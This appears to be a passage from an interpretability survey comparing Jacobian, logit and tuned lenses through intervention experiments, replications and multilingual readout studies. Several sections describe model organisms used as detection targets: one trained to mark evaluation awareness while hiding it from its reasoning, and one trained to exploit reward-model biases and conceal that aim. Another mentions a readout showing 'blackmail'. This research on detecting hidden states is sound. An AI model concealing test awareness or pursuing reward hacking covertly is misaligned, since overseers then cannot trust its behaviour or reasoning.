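The strongest evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from interventions. Each token has a direction at each layer, given by the matching row of W_U J_l. Gurnee and colleagues estimate how much of two such directions a hidden state contains, then swap the amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changed its answer from "8" to "6".

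On 50 two-step questions, the swap put the expected new answer first in 54 percent of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concept started to work about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. If the concept swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of "8", both swaps should start to work at the same layers.

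Another experiment tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap.

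Another experiment started from directions found without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept. The researchers split each direction into a part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce, typically 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when they stopped the remainder from changing the lens directions in later layers. So most of a concept's effect on the answer comes from the small part that the lens can read.

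A token can appear in the readout during a task that doesn't depend on it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a language that the text never named, and swapped that language for another in the model's activations. When they swapped Spanish for French and asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. "Spanish" was also in the readout when they asked the model to continue the passage, but after the same swap it still wrote fluent Spanish.

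On the two-step questions, removing a concept's logit-lens or tuned-lens direction changed the output about half as much as removing its Jacobian-lens direction. The difference is large, but removing either direction still had an effect, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, goes too far in considering the logit lens and tuned lens mostly useless for interventions.

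### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts that models store intermediate concepts in a shared format and that the Jacobian lens finds them better than the logit lens. But he expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives, and recommends using it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them.

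Nanda attributes most of the Jacobian lens's gain over the logit lens to its inclusion of later tokens. At the name "Michael Jordan", for example, a model may retrieve "basketball" long before that word is a likely next token. The logit lens decodes the next token, while the Jacobian lens also includes effects on every later position. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the Jacobian lens to the current position, it beat the logit lens only slightly on their scores, though they report that it still looked better in earlier layers.

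Yan and colleagues studied the same question on Qwen3-8B by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept ranked in the top ten.

| Derivatives included in the lens | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Current position only | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 |
| Strongest 20 percent of position pairs | 22.1 |

Leaving out later positions did little harm here. But Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens, so their test can't show how much of the gain over that lens comes from later tokens. A lens could also get a high count by repeating any concept everywhere, even an irrelevant one.

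Nanda and two junior researchers built their own Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts. They skipped the first four tokens of each text because the states there are unusually large. The results were mixed:

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts in other languages | Succeeded for reading and swapping |
| Misspelled words | Succeeded |
| Word associations | Low scores, but related words ranked well |
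| Two-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda thinks the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from using a weaker model. The result on two-step facts is harder to interpret because, if the directions for "France" and "Paris" both contain something generally French, swapping countries could change the capital without any intermediate step. In Sonnet 4.5, the difference in timing counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the Qwen results can't rule it out because the facts Qwen could recall were too easy.

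A new finding in the replication was that the top tokens on puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry included Chinese phrases for "what does it mean". Each phrase is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary, so the lens could rank it as a whole. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, although the team had chosen those prompts because the tokens were prominent there.

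### The test on GPT-2

An independent researcher got a much worse result for the Jacobian lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models. They compared how highly each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict, using 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer it did slightly better, with a median rank of 220 against 221.

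The first Jacobian lens was fitted on only 30 texts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but refitting it on 150 barely changed the result. A coding error is also unlikely to explain the result. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J_l, and its derivatives matched direct measurements. The choice of positions mattered far more than the number of texts. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still much worse than the logit lens.

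Part of the scores of both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens comes from GPT-2's fixed term, which had a correlation of 0.656 with log token frequency. Subtracting this term made both lenses much worse. At the first layer, the logit lens fell from rank 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer.

The Jacobian lens improved when the researcher kept only the largest 1 percent of the numbers in J_l, winning at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The numbers kept mostly involved two of GPT-2's known extreme dimensions. A lens can evidently score well on next-token prediction by always giving common tokens. A mismatched-prompt control would have shown this, because the readouts hardly changed with the prompt.

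The main result is consistent with Anthropic's, since the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at next-token prediction in Sonnet 4.5. A second test seems more damaging, because it used the tokens that actually came one to five places later. The Jacobian lens did worse there too, by 8 to 9 nats (natural-log units of probability) in the small model and 5 to 7 in the medium one. But the tokens that follow in a text are often common words, which a lens can predict without reading anything specific in the state. The researcher did not test whether either lens finds unspoken concepts, the task on which the Jacobian lens did best in larger models. The tests also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well.

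### Reading a state that the model does not mention

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tested the lens as a detector in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), using labels that don't depend on next-token prediction. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognizes that someone is testing it, and to avoid mentioning this in its reasoning. Each prompt is labeled by whether the symbol appears in the answer. They fitted the lens to the original model, so the fit didn't use any information about what the symbol means.

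Donnelly and colleagues scored prompts by adding up the probability the lens gave to words about evaluation, in some versions subtracting the probability it gave to words about ordinary use. They tried 22 such scores at 11 points in the text. The table gives results just before the model starts to reason. Each number is the chance that a prompt with the symbol scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

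| Prompts | Jacobian lens, best score | Jacobian lens, "Anthropic" score | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The best version of the lens was slightly ahead of the best probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It also beat a method that prompts a specially trained copy of the model to describe its state, which had a median of 0.63. None of the three methods was reliable. The 0.72 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best score after seeing the results.

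The two lens columns come from the same model and position, so how researchers turn a list of tokens into a score clearly matters. The label also limits the test, because the symbol mostly followed the format of exam questions and was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had remarked on the user's intentions. A word list about being tested could fail because the trained model responds to multiple-choice formatting without representing anything like "test".

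### What would reconcile the results

Model size could explain why the Jacobian lens looks useful in some studies and useless in others, but the difference in tasks is at least as likely an explanation. Researchers used the lens to find unspoken concepts in models with 4 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as GPT-2 medium has. Nobody has given GPT-2 the same kind of test, and it may be too weak to answer many two-step questions.

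A fair comparison would use several sizes of one model family and only questions that each model answers correctly. It would fit every lens on the same texts, leave out the first tokens and measure how often the unspoken concept outranks a control of the same type. If the Jacobian lens still did worse than the other lenses in small models but better in large ones, model size would be the better explanation. If it did better in both, the GPT-2 result would mostly be due to using next-token prediction as the test.

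Adding a version of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position to the comparison with the logit lens would show how much of the gain comes from later tokens. Swapping both the concept and the answer at each layer would show whether Qwen's result on two-step facts comes from easy questions or from a difference between models.

The reading half of this experiment would take little work, because Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 open models, although researchers would have to refit some to match the texts. The swaps need more care. Neuronpedia's staff found them easy to overdo in smaller models, where they had to change fewer layers to get the intended answer. If researchers used the same strength for every model size, the lens could look worse in small models only because the swaps had damaged them.

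## Does the text used to fit a lens change the tokens it reports?

Researchers have used decoded tokens to argue that multilingual models compute in English, whatever language they read and write. Some of those tokens come from the Jacobian lens, which researchers must first fit to a body of text. If that text is mostly English, the English tokens could come from the fitting text rather than the model.

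### English words in the middle of other languages

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to four models while they wrote French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, using the French nouns for water, lake and sun. The lens showed the English nouns at intermediate layers before the French ones replaced them. Small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

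They then had each model write 720 sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared among the decoded tokens. For Mandarin, it appeared 71 percent of the time in Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Mandarin is the clearest case because Dutch, French and German share some spellings with English, so a decoded "water" could be Dutch.

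Schut and colleagues also tested the claim without a lens. They built steering vectors for 72 words, such as "animal", from sentences in each language. They added these vectors to the models' states, along with a vector for the output language, and counted an output as a success if it was coherent and contained the target word. Vectors built from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that vectors from every language would work equally well if the models used a language-neutral space.

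That argument depends on the vectors being equally good estimates of the topic. The models were trained on far more English than anything else, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share.

Schut and colleagues' other results are at least as consistent with concepts shared across languages. Facts about capital cities seemed to be in similar layers regardless of language. When they blended the hidden states of the same question in two languages, accuracy stayed roughly between the two languages' accuracies, and the main change was in the language of the answer. The blended answers were most often in English, which could reflect a bias toward English in the last few layers. They also note that Wendler and colleagues (2024), who used the same lens on single-word tasks, concluded that the concepts are language-neutral and only lie closer to English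 words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* similarly suggests, using the Jacobian lens, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some sense "thinks in English". Gurnee and colleagues asked the model, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". It answered 大 ("big"), and at intermediate layers the lens showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The readout also included "Chinese", which may have marked the language for the reply. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

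The researchers fitted this lens on texts resembling the model's training data. They varied the number of texts and the token positions, but they don't report comparing lenses fitted on texts in different languages.

### Latin letters that aren't English

*The Latin Substrate* also used the logit lens and found a related pattern for scripts. Llama-2-13B had to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appeared. These are pieces of "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters. The word isn't English, so Latin letters in a readout don't show that a model is working in English.

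*The Latin Substrate* also located attention heads that control the output script in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers copied the outputs of five heads from runs on Devanagari prompts into runs on romanized Hindi. When they did this at every generated token, the model switched to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying the outputs of five random heads never caused the switch. Copying from romanized runs into Devanagari runs switched the output to Latin letters on 77 percent of prompts. Setting the ten strongest heads to zero turned 20 percent of the Devanagari outputs into Latin letters, but never turned Latin output into Devanagari.

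Latin script looks like a default here. But these interventions change which script the model writes, and none of them removes the romanized form during transliteration to test whether transliteration depends on it. The study presents its readouts as a sign of what a lens can decode, not as direct causal evidence.

### Changing only the fitting text

He and colleagues tested whether the language of the decoded tokens could come from the fitting text, a dependence they call corpus conditionality. They fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese web texts. They then used both lenses to decode the same hidden states, taken at the last token of each of 80 prompts. Because the model and prompts were also the same, any difference in the decoded tokens had to come from the fitting text.

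Ministral-3-8B has two lenses for each language, fitted on separate sets of texts. Comparing them shows how much the top token changes when the texts change but the language doesn't. The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens. The layers are 21, 24, 26 and 29 in Qwen3.5-9B and 22, 26, 28 and 31 in Ministral.

| Model | Lenses compared | Texts per lens | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Last |
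|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | English and Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese Jacobian | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen | English and German Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen | English and German Jacobian | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese ridge | 100 | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen | English Jacobian and English ridge | 100 | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
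| Ministral | English and Chinese Jacobian, first pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral | English and Chinese Jacobian, second pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral | Two English Jacobian | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral | Two Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

On Ministral, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 64 to 100 percent of prompts, while two lenses fitted on text in the same language disagreed on 1 to 10 percent. A researcher who checked an English lens by refitting it on other English texts would therefore see little change and could wrongly conclude that the choice of text hardly matters.

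On Qwen, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts. One of these was a Chinese prompt meaning "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". At layer 26, the English lens ranked "London" first, while the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦 (London) first. The English lens result alone would suggest that the model finds its answer in English and translates it later, but the Chinese lens result gives no sign of translation.

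English and German use the same alphabet, so script can't explain a disagreement between their lenses. He et al. compared the two lenses on 90 prompts, excluding cognates (words that are alike in both languages because of a common origin). The lenses still disagreed on 80 percent of prompts at layer 21 and 29 percent at layer 29.

Tripling the number of texts used to fit each lens, from 100 to 300, never changed the disagreement on Qwen by more than seven percentage points, so the disagreement isn't mainly noise from a small sample. The comparison stops at 300 texts. Anthropic's recipe uses 1,000, which He and colleagues estimate would take about 110 hours on one graphics processor for this model.

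They also counted which script was most common across the layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, it was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This split was less common with lenses fitted on 300 texts, and might be rarer still with 1,000, even if the top tokens kept disagreeing. It disappeared on control prompts about digits and proper nouns, where the expected token is the same in both languages, so the Chinese lens evidently doesn't turn every readout into Chinese characters.

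The fitting text also affects ridge lenses, which are related to the tuned lens. A ridge lens uses a linear map fitted to predict later states, with a penalty on large weights. Ridge lenses fitted to English and Chinese text disagreed even more than the Jacobian ones at the first three layers, but much less at the last. When both were fitted to English text, the Jacobian and ridge lenses still disagreed on 49 to 92 percent of prompts. On Qwen, changing the type of lens mattered about as much as changing the language.

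### Why the fitting language might matter

A likely reason is that the Jacobian lens averages over texts. Averaging cancels effects specific to one text, but if every text is in the same language, the effect of that language remains. Suppose a state contains a language-neutral concept of London, and later layers turn it into whichever word suits the text. The invented figures show how much each word's score rises when that concept gets stronger.

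| Fitting texts | London | 伦敦 |
|---|---|---|
| All English | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All Chinese | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 90 percent English, 10 percent Chinese | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The English and mixed lenses would both report "London", and the Chinese lens would report 伦敦, although the concept in the state belongs to neither language. A lens fitted on typical training data, which is mostly English, could therefore show English words at intermediate layers of a model that doesn't compute in English.

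This explanation fits the digit control, since a digit is the same token in both languages, but it fits the last layers less well. A state close to the output should already contain the word the model is about to write, so the lens should have less effect on the reported token. Disagreement did fall with depth for English and German, but for English and Chinese Jacobian lenses on Qwen it rose again, from 51 percent at layer 26 to 62 percent at layer 29.

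### What the disagreeing tokens have in common

To compare the features behind the words, He and colleagues used Sparse Readout Prism, their dictionary of features learned from the rows of W_U. The dictionary doesn't depend on the lens, so it can describe "London" and 伦敦 in the same terms. For each lens, they found the dominant feature, which contributed most to the top token's score. In the London example, the dominant feature was the same for both words.

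| Model | Lenses compared (100 texts each) | Same dominant feature, earliest layer | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | English and Chinese Jacobian | 26% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Qwen | English and German Jacobian | 36% | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese ridge | 11% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Ministral | English and Chinese Jacobian, first pair | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |
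| Ministral | Two English Jacobian | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

These figures include prompts on which both lenses ranked the same token first, where a shared feature is expected. When the top tokens differed, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses still had the same dominant feature in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and 60 to 61 percent on Ministral. So a good part of the disagreement comes from the lenses reporting different words for the same content.

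The agreement extends beyond one feature. He and colleagues listed every feature's contribution to each top token and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the contributions are in the same proportions. Over all prompts and layers, English and Chinese lenses averaged about 0.70. Two Ministral lenses in the same language averaged 0.98 to 0.99, and lists for different concepts from the same kind of task averaged less than 0.10. The low similarity between different concepts, like a mismatched-prompt control, makes it unlikely that the shared features are just ones that contribute to every token.

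For the Qwen cases with different top tokens, the similarity was 0.54. It was still 0.44 after He and colleagues removed the dominant features.

The remaining disagreements are harder to explain. In 56 percent of the Qwen cases and about 40 percent of the Ministral ones, the dominant features differed as well. The lenses may have picked out different content, or the dictionary may have divided similar content between several features, as it does between training runs. The dictionary's training also favoured tokens from English text, so it may describe Chinese rows less well. Agreement was lowest at the earliest layer in every comparison between languages, which is a problem for anyone studying what a model does before its output is settled.

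Even a perfect match between the features in the two readouts wouldn't show whether the model was using an English representation, a Chinese one or neither. The features describe the unembedding matrix, where the rows for "London" and 伦敦 have something in common because both words suit similar contexts. Finding that common part in both readouts shows only that both lenses recovered something about London from the state.

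### Does the logit lens escape the problem?

The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this experiment doesn't directly undermine the results from Schut and colleagues or *The Latin Substrate*. The logit lens also gives some support to the Anthropic example. On the antonym prompt, Gurnee and colleagues found that it too gave "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer, and those English words can't have come from fitting text.

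But language can affect a logit-lens readout through the vocabulary and W_U. *The Latin Substrate* notes that Llama-3's tokenizer breaks Devanagari characters into byte fragments. A Hindi word in Devanagari then has no single token that could rank high, while the same word in Latin script may need only a few recognizable pieces.

A small difference in the rows can also determine the language of the top token. Suppose the first coordinate of a state represents London and the second represents language, with negative values for Chinese. If the row for "London" is (1.05, 0.5) and the row for 伦敦 is (1, −0.5), the state (3, −0.1) gives "London" a score of 3.10 and 伦敦 a score of 3.05. The English word ranks first, even though the state's language coordinate is slightly negative, because its row has a slightly larger first coordinate.

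The logit lens can also decode non-English tokens from English text. He and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-2B on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it was". At the second "it", an intermediate layer gave the Chinese token for "worst", the word that Dickens uses three words later. On an English sentence about a simple network architecture, Ministral gave "einf", the start of the German word for "simple", and then "straightforward" at a later layer in the same position. The reasoning applied to the antonym prompt would imply that Qwen processes the Dickens sentence in Chinese. These are selected tokens from a few prompts, and many of the tokens around them are nonsense, but they show that the language of one decoded word is weak evidence of the language a model works in.

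A model's training seems to affect which language appears in the decoded tokens. Schut and colleagues cite logit-lens work by Zhong and colleagues (2024), who found that two models with substantial Japanese training were centred on Japanese. This could be because those models compute in Japanese, or because training on Japanese text shaped their unembedding matrices.

### How much of the English claim rests on interventions

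The antonym swap is the best evidence for the English claim, because changing two English directions changed a Chinese answer. Similar swaps worked in the replication on Qwen, so the directions contain something the models use. But the direction for "big" probably overlaps with the one for 大, just as the rows for "London" and 伦敦 share features, so swapping it could change a language-neutral concept of size that this lens labels in English.

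When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model still continued a passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. This suggests that some language processing doesn't depend on these directions. So even if English directions matter for finding an antonym, the model may do other things with Chinese or Spanish text without going through English.

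A more decisive test would repeat the antonym swap with the Chinese words' directions, at the same layers and strength, using lenses fitted separately on English and Chinese. If the English directions changed the answer more often under both lenses, English would have a special role in the computation. If the Chinese directions worked equally well, "big" would only be the English name for a concept that the model uses in both languages.

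## Why does instability across prompts limit claims about what a layer represents?

Researchers usually publish a token list to support a claim such as "layer 20 represents the country a landmark is in". The argument that instability limits such claims has three premises:

1. A claim about what a layer represents generalizes over prompts.
2. The token list from one prompt is one sample of the layer's behaviour.
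3. If the list changes when the relevant content does not, the list doesn't identify that content.

If a layer's list of decoded tokens changes across prompts, the list can't establish by itself that the layer represents a landmark's country. The layer may still represent the country, and the changing list still contains some information about the hidden state. But a researcher can't conclude from one word on one list that the layer generally represents what the word names, or from two different lists that two states have different content.

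It is hard to show that the relevant content stayed the same across prompts. Two prompts about the Eiffel Tower may produce different content at a given position, and using the decoded token lists to check this is circular, so some of the evidence has to come from outside the readout.

### Finding out why a list changed

A list can change because the state's content changed, because tokens with nearly equal scores swapped ranks, or because the decoder picked up something irrelevant. Each cause has its own test, and more than one can affect the same pair of lists.

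| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different content in the state | Copy the state from one prompt into the run on the other | The model's answer follows the copied state |
| Near-ties | Look up how the missing tokens rank under the other prompt | They are just below the cutoff |
| The decoder | Decode the same states with a different lens | The lists now agree, and copying the state leaves the answer unchanged |

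A test that copies a state from one prompt into another needs a control that copies in a state from an unrelated prompt. If the control also leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not use that position to answer, and the test doesn't show what the state contains.

A layer's content does change when one word is used with two meanings. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared pairs such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief" in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The states for the shared word differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the late ones, but the next-token predictions diverged most in the final layers.

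Similar states can lead to very different predictions. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a token whose unembedding row is (0, 1) scores 1 for the first and −1 for the second. High cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the content stayed the same.

Scott and colleagues also copied states between contexts and report that differences in late layers directly determine the output. Few layers remain after that point to change the result, so this finding is not very surprising. One example pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical through "bank", so only a swap at a later word could have any effect.

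A researcher can isolate the decoder's effect by keeping the state fixed and changing only the lens. He et al. decoded the same state as "London" with a lens fitted to English and as 伦敦 with one fitted to Chinese.

### Two models that compute the same thing

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that only the last layers have to match W_U, so a decoder can also give different results for two models that behave identically.

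Suppose model A has two tokens, "yes" with the row (1, 0) and "no" with the row (0, 1). Before the last layer, its state is (1, 0). The last layer rotates the state by 90 degrees to (0, 1), so the model outputs "no". Model B has the same state, but its last layer leaves it alone and its unembedding matrix includes the rotation. If R is the rotation and W is model A's unembedding matrix, then

logits of A = W (R h)

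logits of B = (W R) h

These are equal for every state h, so no prompt can make the models' outputs differ. Ignoring normalization, the lenses give the following scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "yes" | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Row for "no" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| State before the last layer | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| State after the last layer | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Final scores for "yes" and "no" | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
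| Logit lens before the last layer | 1 and 0, "yes" | 0 and 1, "no" |
| Jacobian lens before the last layer | 0 and 1, "no" | 0 and 1, "no" |

The logit lens multiplies the same state by W in model A and by W R in model B, so it decodes the state as "yes" in one model and "no" in the other. The state has the same effect on the output in both models, so the difference comes entirely from where each model performs the rotation.

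The Jacobian lens corrects for this. The derivative of the last layer is R in model A and the identity matrix in model B, but the lens computes W R h for both.

This agreement doesn't establish that the state "represents no", because the vectors are also compatible with model A having worked out "yes" and then followed an instruction to give the opposite answer. In that case, a person might find the logit lens's "yes" more informative.

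The result also depends on which later state the lens targets. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) treats the target layer as a separate choice when defining the lens. If a researcher targeted model A's state just before the rotation, the derivative would be the identity matrix and the lens would give "yes".

### Why nonlinear layers are harder

The Jacobian lens works perfectly in this example because the last layer applies the same rotation to every prompt. In a real model, the effect of a later layer depends on the rest of the state and on the other tokens.

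Suppose model A's last layer rotates the state one way on 60 percent of texts and the opposite way on the other 40 percent. The average derivative is 0.6R − 0.4R = 0.2R. For the state (1, 0), the lens gives "yes" a score of 0 and "no" a score of 0.2 on every prompt. But when the rotation goes the opposite way, the final state is (0, −1), and the model answers "yes" because 0 is higher than −1. The lens's readout is therefore stable across prompts, but it favors the wrong token on 40 percent of them. With an even split, the average would be zero and the lens would give both tokens the same score.

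In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which changes how the model should process everything after it. They warn that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". To test this, they trained small transformers on sequences in which one symbol determined whether the next symbol showed a hidden value or its opposite. For an ideal predictor, the effects of the shown value cancel to an average of zero when the two cases are equally common. In the transformers, these effects were much more consistent across contexts than the theory predicted, so the cancellation may be less severe in trained models.

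Curvature causes a similar problem even when the layer's rule never changes. Suppose the final score for "no" is x² and the score for "yes" is always 0.5. The model answers "no" when x is 1 and when x is −1, but the slopes of the "no" score at those points are 2 and −2. If both values are equally common, the average slope is zero and the lens shows no effect.

A Jacobian can still closely approximate one layer's response to a small change in its input; *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports an error of about 5 percent. A lens readout relies on a stronger approximation, because it multiplies the whole state by a Jacobian averaged over many layers and texts.

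*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that a linear map can reproduce a model's computation almost exactly for one input, although the model is nonlinear. A map built for one prompt avoids the error from averaging across prompts, but each prompt then has its own decoder. If the decoded tokens differ between two prompts, the researcher has to find out whether the state changed or the map did.

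### Changes that a good readout should show

Hidden states are supposed to vary with the prompt, so instability in the decoded tokens limits claims about what a layer represents only when the relevant content stays the same. When that content changes, an unchanged token list may be worse than one that varies.

In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user says that they took some Tylenol and that their pain is gone. When the dose was 1,000 milligrams, the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "safely", "safe" and "maximum" at the word "is". At 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, it gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, before its training as an assistant, the lens gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, which is a more stable list but contains nothing about the danger.

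In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues kept a passage the same and changed the question before it. One question asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the other asked for that word's part of speech. Tokens related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage when the question was about the part of speech and at none when it was about the next word, even though the model correctly answered with an adjective. The model evidently used the grammatical information in both cases, but the question affected whether tokens naming it appeared in the readout. A researcher who saw only the readout for the next-word question might wrongly conclude that the model had no information about parts of speech at those positions.

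The words in a list can also change across prompts while their meaning stays the same, as with synonyms and translations. A researcher can allow for this by comparing the features underlying the tokens, or by grouping equivalent words before looking at the results. Treating "London" and 伦敦 as equivalent can support a claim that the layer has something to do with London, but not that it represents the English word, which matters for any argument that the model thinks in English.

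### Single prompts and interventions

Some claims concern only one prompt. If a model does something alarming, an investigator may want to know what led to that action, whether or not it would happen again. A surprising token can be useful in such an investigation even if it doesn't recur. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers these investigations one of the most promising uses of the Jacobian lens.

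But interpreting that token still relies on other prompts, even for a claim about a single event. The lens shows that the state has a high score for "blackmail". To conclude that the model was considering blackmail, the investigator needs to know that this score is usually high when blackmail is relevant and low when it isn't.

Interventions can support a claim even when the token list is unstable, because they test a direction's effect instead of its place in a ranking. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They again split each concept's average state into a part that Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped it for another concept's lens part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials.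 When they swapped the remainder at the same strength, it did so in 5 percent.

This is good evidence that the lens directions affect what the model reports, and it would still be good evidence if the concept's rank in the token lists varied. Because the evidence comes from the intervention, the researcher has to repeat the intervention across prompts. A swap that works on one wording of a question and fails on the others supports the claim about the layer no better than an unstable list does.

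An intervention can also fail because the lens direction is only approximate. Nanda expects this error to matter more when researchers change a state than when they read it. Removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and adding more of that direction also adds more of the error.

### Stable lists can be uninformative

A list of decoded tokens can be stable across prompts without describing their content. A lens that returned "the", a comma and a line break for every state would be perfectly stable. One version of the Jacobian lens came close to this on GPT-2, where only nine filler tokens ever ranked first.

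A stable token can also reflect the model's training. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The tokens "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts on all kinds of prompts, including unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither token appeared in the readouts of a comparison model without that training. Their persistence is evidence about the trained model, but not about how it multiplies 17 by 23.

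A useful readout therefore has to stay fairly stable when only the prompt's wording changes and vary when its content changes. Overlap tests can measure both.

### Phantom specialization

Researchers who study circuits have a similar problem. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model. When two circuits differ, researchers often infer that the model uses two mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing how common the input words were while keeping the task the same.

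In the copying task, each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. Makou and colleagues divided the words into four frequency bands, added a mixed condition and searched for circuits in five Pythia models. They ran the search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. In the largest model, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. For circuits of equal size, this means sharing about 56 percent and 54 percent of their connections, respectively. Most of the disagreement between circuits was present even within a single band.

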